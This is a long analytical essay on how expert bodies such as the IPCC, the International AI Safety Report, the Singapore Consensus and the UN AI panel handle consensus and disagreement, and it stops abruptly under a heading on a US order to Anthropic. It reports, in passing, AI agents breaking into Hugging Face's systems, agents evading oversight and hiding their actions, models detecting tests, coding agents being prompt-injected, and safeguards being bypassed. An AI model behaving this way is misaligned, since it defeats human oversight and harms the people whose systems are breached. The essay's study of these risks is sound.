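Authors judge the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement about it (low, medium or high), then combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. High agreement and several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way would justify high or very high confidence. There is no formula for combining them, so two teams could choose different levels for the same evidence and agreement.

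Confidence is a judgement about whether a finding is valid. For the probability of an outcome, the IPCC has a separate set of words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". They are also wide, so a reader who sees only the word "unlikely" can't tell whether the chance is one in four or one in a thousand.

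A die illustrates the difference between the confidence and likelihood scales. Someone who has tested a fair die can have very high confidence that a six is unlikely, since its probability is about 17%. If nobody has tested the die and it may be loaded, they shouldn't call a six "about as likely as not", because Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve that phrase for probabilities that authors have some basis for estimating. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and not give a probability.

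Some findings depend on others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an ice sheet begins to collapse this century, and a 90% chance that the sea rises by more than a metre if it does. Such a rise is "very likely" after a collapse begins, but the chance of both happening is 9%, which is "very unlikely". A city planning its sea defences needs to know both likelihoods. The guidance asks authors to judge the two steps separately.

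Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that authors stick too closely to the numbers in earlier reports. One remedy they suggest is for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts. The Delphi study of AI risks similarly collected a first round of ratings before anyone saw the group's answers.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

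The IPCC's 2007 summary of the physical science of climate change did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea levels by about five metres.

That summary projected a rise in sea level of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) points out that this range mostly covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions, and the gradual response of ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to slide into the sea much faster.

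In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating sheet of ice on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The ice-sheet models of the time did not reproduce the collapse or the shelf's effect on the glaciers.

The IPCC's previous assessment, in 2001, had included a figure for how much West Antarctica might add to sea level after 2100. It had also given a wider range of sea-level rise for this century, with a higher upper limit. So the 2007 summary made sea-level rise look better understood just after new observations had shown that the models were inadequate.

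Oppenheimer and colleagues blame the drive for consensus. Suppose nine authors think the sea could rise by at most 60 centimetres, and a tenth thinks it will probably rise by less than that but could rise by two metres. All ten can honestly sign a sentence saying that the rise will probably be between 20 and 60 centimetres, but that sentence omits the possibility of a two-metre rise.

Others disputed this account. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a published reply, called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that premature consensus had led the report's authors to understate the risk. O'Reilly (2009), who studied how these projections developed, reports that the scientists who wrote the 2007 assessment thought they lacked a sufficient basis for an estimate. A later paper by O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer describes a consensus that broke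 down between the two assessments, according to the abstract Curry (2012) reproduces in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. On that reading, the scientists left out the figure because they no longer agreed on one.

Declining to invent a number was defensible, but the remaining range looked complete. The summary did acknowledge that ice sheets might contribute more, and another part of the assessment (IPCC, 2007) discussed the near-total loss of the West Antarctic ice. However, a climate scientist told IEEE Spectrum that the IPCC did not say "the two things at once", so reporters and officials treated the range as the full estimate.

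Oppenheimer and colleagues compare this with the ozone layer. From 1974, researchers projected ozone loss with models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most of them had discounted. In 1985, scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that the models could not explain. These two cases show that the least understood part of a problem may be the most important. Critics of consensus choose cases where experts underestimated a danger, so we cannot tell from these two how often that happens.

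The 2010 guidance would have helped because it encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with very large effects, even if only in words. A team following it could have labeled the range "limited evidence, low agreement" and explained that rapid ice loss might push the total far above it.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The chair of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) has more power than any IPCC author. Under the report's rules, the chair chooses the writers and has the final say on its scope and wording. The UK announced at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that it had given the job to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

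Bengio and colleagues report that more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The full draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

The 24 senior advisers hold very different views. They include Stuart Russell, who has warned about advanced AI for years, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers because he found its questions too apocalyptic. The 18 companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know things about their own models that outsiders don't, but they have an interest in seeing the dangers described mildly.

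The panel consists of professors, civil servants and a few people from business. Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that he had acted as a link to the country's AI experts. The panel gives only technical feedback and has no vote on the text.

The report is usually described as guided by over 100 experts, but those experts had very unequal influence. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. Such disclaimers are common, but this one is accurate, because no rule requires contributors to accept the final text. The "high degree of convergence" that Bengio and colleagues report on the core findings is the writers' own judgement of how far people agreed.

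A secretariat of civil servants at the British institute that tests AI models collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host. Bengio has written that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

### How the AI report handles disagreement

Under the 2024 rules, the chair and the secretariat are to seek consensus within the panel. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

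The first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), has a one-page section called "Differing views". The next edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the 2026 edition have no such section. In the 2026 chapter on loss of control, where dissent would be least surprising, the footnotes only clarify definitions.

The writers may have dealt with objections in the drafts, or panel members may have seen little point in a footnote. The rules also formally covered only the interim and full versions of the first report. However, the UK government's page on the procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still describes the option to note dissent, and officials updated that page in July 2025, while the second report was being prepared.

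The writers describe disagreement in the main text, usually without saying who holds which view. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They cite six sources for the first view and four for the second. They explain that the experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

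That explanation is useful, but the chapter gives no probabilities and doesn't indicate how many experts are on each side. A minister could not tell from it whether those who believe in catastrophe are a tenth of the field or half of it. In the 2023 survey, for example, the median AI researcher gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance, and superforecasters have given much lower figures. Such figures are imprecise and depend on how the question is worded, but the IPCC's guidance allows authors to use formal surveys of experts as evidence of likelihood. A minister would learn more from a range of under 1% to over 10% than from "some" and "others".

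The risk of losing control of AI would probably rate as "limited evidence, low agreement" in the IPCC's terms. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that the evidence for risks from future AI relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They also use words such as "likely" without attaching percentages, as in their statement that general-purpose AI "will likely automate" many mental tasks.

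The AI report describes a frightening possibility over several pages but gives readers no number to help them weigh it. The 2007 climate summary had the opposite weakness, because it gave a precise range but left out a frightening possibility.

Over time, the writers have put more emphasis on agreement. In 2024 and 2025, they wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". In 2026, they wrote only that they "differ on some points". The points listed in the 2026 edition's conclusion are still major: how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether current precautions will be good enough.

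Contributors agreed on three core findings: AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, there is much more evidence for several risks, and methods for managing risk are getting better but are still insufficient. These findings mainly describe the direction of change, so someone who expects AI to level off soon and someone who fears human extinction could both accept them.

Stressing agreement may make the report more useful to governments. When the interim version came out, Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* treated the lack of agreement as the main news. An official who doesn't want to act can cite that headline as a reason. But disagreement about the severity of the risks is also one of the most important things for governments to know about, because it determines how much they should be willing to spend on precautions.

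### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

To concentrate on "emerging risks", the 2026 edition dropped the sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which had taken up about 29 of the 95 pages on risks in 2025. It also dropped the sections on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries and on the dangers of relying on a few large companies. A new section on human autonomy covers over-reliance and AI companions.

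Bengio writes in the foreword that the report's scope was narrowed after extensive consultation. Bengio and colleagues justify the narrower scope by citing the high uncertainty about emerging risks, the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which can cover the broader concerns, and the Bletchley summit declaration, which said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. The declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported the broader scope equally well.

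There are good practical reasons for a narrower report, since a team of 30 that has to produce a new edition every year can't cover everything well, and a few pages on copyright would add little to what lawyers have already written. But the writers did not apply their test consistently. They kept the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and described these harms as well documented. If a well-documented harm can still count as emerging, it is unclear why biased medical advice from a frontier model does not count too. Climate damage from ever larger data centres is also hard to separate from the frontier, since training and running the most capable models takes a great deal of computing power.

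Relying on other bodies is also risky. The UN panel was only just being set up when the 2026 edition appeared, so for a while no comparable international report covered the topics Bengio and colleagues had left out.

Public criticism of the change has been less direct. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a panel discussion about the report at the 2026 summit in India. One speaker, whom the summary calls only Alondra, argued for more attention to "systemic risk", including loss of autonomy, manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion. The 2026 edition at least partly covers the first three, so the speaker was mostly arguing about which of the risks still in the report deserve attention, and only partly objecting to what the writers had removed.

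### The missing American nominee

Thirty countries nominated members of the panel for the 2025 edition, and 29 did so for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). The missing country is the United States. This is easy to overlook because the 2026 edition often refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

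The United States initially took part in the *International AI Safety Report*. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was its nominee for the 2025 edition, and the UK government's panel list of 4 July 2025 still included Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. Bengio has said that the US government gave feedback on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version.

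The United States has not publicly explained its decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about it. Officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have wanted to avoid another international commitment. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, which fits the second explanation but is only circumstantial evidence for it.

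Despite the refusal, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and other American universities helped write the 2026 edition, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. The US government could not delay publication because panel members have no veto. Under the IPCC's rules, it would have had to negotiate over the sentences it disliked, which might have produced a weaker summary, but one the US approved.

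### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has tried another approach, asking experts to agree on research priorities rather than on how dangerous AI is. It held a conference in April 2025 that led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published on 8 May. A second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published in July.

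The 2025 version sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 version added a fourth, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and trials of how chatbots affect mental health, with a gradual rollout like a new medicine's. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

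More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from several governments also took part, but none from the US government are listed. All of them contributed as individuals, so their participation did not commit their companies or ministries to anything.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities helps every party, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. A Chinese company and an American one can both benefit from a better test for dangerous biological knowledge without revealing how they train their models. They acknowledge that this holds less well where safety research involves valuable secrets.

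People can also agree on research more easily because they don't have to agree on how great the danger is. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of losing control of AI at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. Both can support better tests of whether models evade oversight, since the first expects reassuring results and the second expects alarming ones. If they had to write a sentence together about how likely loss of control is, they would probably attribute different views to "some experts" and "others".

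Dividing a budget would be a harder test of agreement than writing the Singapore documents, because they list many priorities and adding one takes nothing away from the rest. If the two researchers had to split 100 million dollars between loss of control, online fraud and mental health, they might agree on very little. In the Delphi study, where experts could choose only three of 24 concerns, no concern was chosen by much more than a quarter of the experts.

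The conference's agreement on the need for more research is also not very surprising, since the participants were researchers. But the contributors admit that research may not be the main obstacle. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For sexual images of children, they say that the science is comparatively mature and that the main problem is getting companies to adopt common standards. The same people might well disagree about who should impose such standards and with what penalties.

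The Singapore documents describe dangers to explain why their priorities matter. The 2026 version states that people can consistently get around the safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. It also calls the tendency of AI systems to undermine oversight a major practical challenge for safety testing. Bengio and colleagues were more reserved in February, writing that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. The two statements are compatible, since a system can spoil a test without being able to escape human control. The February edition used only evidence published before December 2025, so its assessment predates the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

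Agreement between the AI Safety Report and the Singapore project isn't independent confirmation, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and sits on the Singapore steering committee, as do several of the report's senior advisers. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the Singapore project's lead writers, also worked on the report. A separate group with the same evidence might have chosen different priorities.

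### Speed, governments and dissent

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people agree on | Findings about the climate | Findings about AI's abilities, risks and safeguards | Priorities for research |
| Speed | About six years per assessment | About a year per edition, with short updates in between | A few weeks to about two months after a conference |
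| Role of governments | They approve the summary line by line | They nominate advisers, who can only comment | Singapore hosts, and officials contribute as individuals |
| Treatment of dissent | Delegates negotiate the wording and may have a differing view recorded | The chair decides, and panel members may have their views noted | The text mentions some disagreement |

Even a yearly report on AI can be out of date by the time it is published. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had passed a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had become more capable since the text was written. Under IPCC rules, publication might have taken even longer, because 30 governments would have had to agree on the summary.

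Some experts would like governments to be more involved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises proposals by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis for a UN panel. Their suggestions include involving policymakers, as the IPCC does, and covering AI's benefits as well as its risks, so that more countries take an interest. Governments that helped write a text are more likely to use it. But the dispute over AI risk is partly about which harms count, and line-by-line negotiation would let any government press to remove the harms it would rather not discuss.

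Oppenheimer and colleagues also suggested that climate science could use short reports on particular dangers, written by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". This approach might suit AI better than climate science. One team could make the best case that loss of control is a serious risk this decade, another could make the best case that it isn't, and each could state what evidence would change its mind. The adversarial collaboration between forecasters suggests that neither team would persuade the other, but governments would at least see the strongest arguments on both sides.

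A smaller change would fit the existing AI report. Before drafting began, each writer and adviser could privately estimate the probability of a few clearly defined outcomes, as the IPCC's guidance recommends. The report could then print the range and distribution of answers without names. This would take each person perhaps an hour, require no government's approval, and show readers how many experts hold the views the report attributes to "some" and to "others".

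## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and its independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to review research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It is newer than the International AI Safety Report and covers a much broader subject. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the panel's text. But governments created the panel, a UN office supports it and outside donors help fund it, so critics have asked how independent it is.

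### How governments created the panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. It gives panel members three-year terms and requires them to serve in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Every year the panel must write a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning the panel should inform governments' choices without telling them what to choose. It can also publish shorter thematic briefs.

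Negotiators excluded military AI from the panel's work. The opening of the June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement. In the July draft, they applied the limit to the panel's own activities. The panel can therefore study how terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, but not how an army might do so.

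Anyone could apply to join the panel. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. The General Assembly then voted on the whole list at once. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

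The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. Countries voted on all 40 names at once, so Ukraine could not reject one person without withholding support from the other 39.

The members come from 37 countries, and 19 of them are women. Two are American, despite the US vote. Eight are from African countries, a fifth of the total and a far larger share than in the Delphi study of AI risks.

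### The dispute over links to governments

Oweke (2026), who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, to give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

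Both positions have some merit. A government that dislikes a finding could use even a loose link to get it softened. But scientists who never hear from governments may answer questions that few ministers are asking, and a poor country may see little reason to act on a report it didn't help shape.

The two sides agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, though four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. They also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for donations and for responsibility over AI. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

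Because governments could not agree on detailed principles, they passed a vague resolution that left out how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide its rules, but the AI panel has to write its own. Before the panel's members first met, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. The panel had apparently published no such rules by early December 2026.

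The gap leaves the members free, but they would have no published procedure to cite if a company, a donor or a UN official pressed them to change a sentence.

### The Preliminary Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, four months after the members first met. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said that they wrote it in about a month and a half. It covers seven domains:

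| Domain | Example from the report |
|---|---|
| AI science | Top scores on a very hard exam for AI rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. |
| Economy | Employment fell by about 15%, in relative terms, among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect. |
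| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Further training can make a language model up to 51% more persuasive. |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. |
| Governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few people measure whether they work. |

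The panel mainly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It also stressed how few countries and companies control the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries combined have 10%.

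The members describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to use it. For example, a minister who waits for economists to explain why the American and Danish jobs figures in the table differ may end up relying on data about models no longer in use.

### Children, languages and unequal access

The 2026 International AI Safety Report left out bias, privacy and environmental damage to focus on emerging risks. The UN panel covers all three, along with children's rights, endangered cultures, the world's languages and the benefits of AI.

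The two agendas are hard to separate when it comes to language. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Someone who reserves "safety" for catastrophes would call this a quality problem, although it could kill a patient. But the panel also found that AI models are more likely to produce unsafe outputs in languages for which they have little training data. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but agrees in another language, its poor coverage of that language is a safety problem even under the narrow definition.

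Unequal access is less often treated as a safety issue. The panel argues that a country can have many chatbots and still lack the computing power, data and expertise to inspect them, adapt them or influence how companies build them. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. A foreign hospital or ministry that depended on either model would have had no say in the decision.

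The broad scope also leaves little room to assess individual studies. For example, the members cite the Polish colonoscopy study in half a sentence about AI's effects on skill, without mentioning the doubts about whether the doctors in it had lost any. A reader who wants to know how strong the evidence is on a particular risk will often have to look elsewhere.

### What the panel means by "broad consensus"

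In a disclaimer, the members describe the text as "a broad consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This differs from the two usual kinds of consensus because the panel neither reported a numerical threshold for agreement, as a Delphi study would, nor required every member to accept a common text.

Ressa described the report in stronger terms at its launch. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, she called it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If, for example, three members thought the passages on loss of control were exaggerated, the disclaimer would still be accurate but Ressa's description would not, and readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

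Ressa also explained that a group of 40 scientists moves towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim. Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed much the same tendency for leaving rapid ice loss out of the 2007 climate summary. Agreement reached this way could hide the views of members who are much more worried than the text suggests, as well as those who are less worried.

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, accused the panel of downplaying its disagreements. They point out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and that 40 experts from different fields and regions can be expected to disagree. They want the panel to set out competing views, explain the basis for each, and use standard terms for how certain it is.

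This criticism doesn't apply to the panel's discussion of economics, which gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with a collapse in wages, and explains that the forecasters make different assumptions. The criticism is fair on loss of control. The members write that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems become more independent, but they give no probability and no opposing view, even though forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe differ by large factors. At the launch, Bengio mentioned researchers who think that AI progress has plateaued, though he saw no evidence for their view.

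### How the panel chose its topics and evidence

Tucker and colleagues also ask why catastrophic risk and frontier AI are so prominent, while the everyday harms of existing systems get "much thinner treatment". They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but without a published method for ranking topics, nobody can tell whether a risk is prominent because the evidence is strong or because of who took part.

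The panel gives two of its seven domains to rights, culture and children and returns to inequality throughout, so the complaint about thin treatment is hard to support if judged by space. The complaint is stronger if judged by the headline findings, which Ressa summed up at the launch as the pace of progress, the concentration of power and the lack of guaranteed control. The complaint about method holds in either case, because the members say only that they focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without explaining how they identified them.

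An article in Tech Policy Press, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, goes further, arguing that the panel's definition of AI reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk. The definition describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who build them. Elsewhere in the report, however, the panel's members stress that private firms decide which data and safeguards to use, and they trace the harm from AI persuasion mainly to choices about design and deployment.

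More seriously, Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel relies on evidence from AI developers and organisations close to them without saying how it corrects for possible bias. The panel itself warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Yet its account of AI hacking, for example, relies on Anthropic's announcement about its own Mythos model and on a post by Mozilla, which had used the model to find faults in its Firefox browser. The panel may have had little choice, because few outsiders had access to the model, but it could have labelled such claims as the developer's own.

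The UN panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report should not count as separate evidence either, because the panel cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma, and Bengio chaired the work on both.

### Donors, interests and the UN's own role

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which meant no new budget, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came originally from the technology industry. The panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without these donors.

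The resolution requires donations to be public. The panel names its donors, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, conditions or breakdown between money and in-kind support. They also found no list of individual members' interests. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN panel has neither published its members' declarations nor announced a committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that it do both and set rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They also want donations pooled so that no government's money is tied to a particular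 report.

The critics have interests too, which they disclosed. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the criticism has received money from the Omidyar Network. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is less critical of the donors. It argues that rich countries have a greater responsibility to pay, as long as poorer countries gain expertise and a share in running the work.

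The dispute intensified in September. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (*Byline Times*, 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The UN's public statements include no such admission. Its FAQ repeats that members must disclose their interests, and a press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

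Those assurances concern interference by the UN, so they do not address an allegation about ties to companies' funders. The word "conflict" could also cover cases that differ greatly in seriousness. A member who declares a grant from a company's investor has a formal conflict but has followed the rules. It would be much worse if that member had then drafted the passage on the company. Published declarations and a record of who worked on which chapter would let outsiders tell the two cases apart.

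The panel is also less independent of the UN than the press release suggests. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting, though they answered to the panel on content, and nine rapporteurs came from UN agencies and departments. The members write that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this kind, and call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. They may well believe this, and it may be true, but it comes close to a recommendation and favours the organisation that houses them.

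### The first thematic brief

The panel has published one thematic brief since July, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*. It covers a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were gathering in New York.

Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. According to the press release, the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more about how companies train agents, because current training methods may produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe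 loss of control.

The panel considers control lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the usual definition, which also requires that control be hard to regain. If people failed to stop an agent one time in ten, the panel's definition would probably count that as a loss of control because they could not stop it reliably, even if they regained control within minutes.

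Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI. They ask why the panel chose this incident first, and would prefer that governments use established rules on corporate liability. The panel's comments on cybersecurity show that it did not ignore the company's part. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be negligent in letting a misaligned agent reach the internet. But a government that blames the training methods will fund alignment research, while one that blames the company will use fines and lawsuits.

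### What the panel can do that others cannot

The strongest argument for the panel is that no other body combines its range of countries and subjects with its freedom from government approval. Oweke sees no equivalent institution that could replace it if it failed. The panel also works far faster than the IPCC. It produced its first report within five months of its appointment and a brief on a summer incident by September. This speed has a drawback, though, since Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

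Bengio defends the decision not to make recommendations by distinguishing truth from preferences. He told reporters that "the truth gets distorted" when the two mix, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. The members have not kept to this entirely. They write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, which is a preference, though one most governments would probably accept.

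Judging the panel on a preliminary report alone would be unfair. The members listed subjects on which they could not reach confident conclusions, including jobs, environmental damage and whether governance works, and they plan to consult more outside experts. Their next annual report is due in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. They have several months to publish their rules, explain how they rank risks and show where they disagree, and they don't need permission from governments to do so.

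Governments still have one form of influence over the panel. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, at the session that opens in September 2027. No delegation can delete text from the panel's next report, but the members will be writing it shortly before governments can vote on the panel's future.

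## What the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China count as an AI safety problem

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report can only inform governments. Each government decides which AI harms to treat as safety problems. This table summarises the main official texts of four jurisdictions up to early December 2026.

| | Risks in the main texts | Who the texts aim to protect | Who decides |
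|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign AI systems and, since September 2026, models that hack on their own | The country's security and its AI industry | The White House, the Commerce Department and the companies |
| United Kingdom | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control | National security and the public | Ministers set the institute's remit |
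| European Union | Unsafe products, violations of rights and "systemic risk" | Anyone in the EU whom an AI system affects | EU lawmakers, with the European Commission and national regulators |
| China | Forbidden political content, discrimination, crime and loss of control | The state, social order and users | The internet regulator and other state bodies |

These are the risks that the texts name, and agencies may lack the money or the legal power to do much about them.

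### American agreements with AI companies

In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" probably makes loss of control a lower priority, since it is easier to show that a model can write attack code today than that a future one will escape human control. But it doesn't explain why discrimination is missing from the list, since a tester can quickly demonstrate it by changing the names in a set of prompts.

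CAISI tests American AI for dangers, but it also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which means arguing against some other countries' safety rules.

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements to get access to models. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that CAISI reached such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Officials said they had renegotiated deals from Joe Biden's presidency, so the testing has changed less than CAISI's new name suggests.

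On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary way for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, the order also directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find and fix software flaws.

The government did not publish the framework for reviewing models under this order, so outsiders can't tell which risks the reviewers check for. Fortune (2026) describes a reported 30-day review, during which a company would keep its model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access. Companies that work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit theirs. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the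 framework and develop it openly.

### The order to Anthropic

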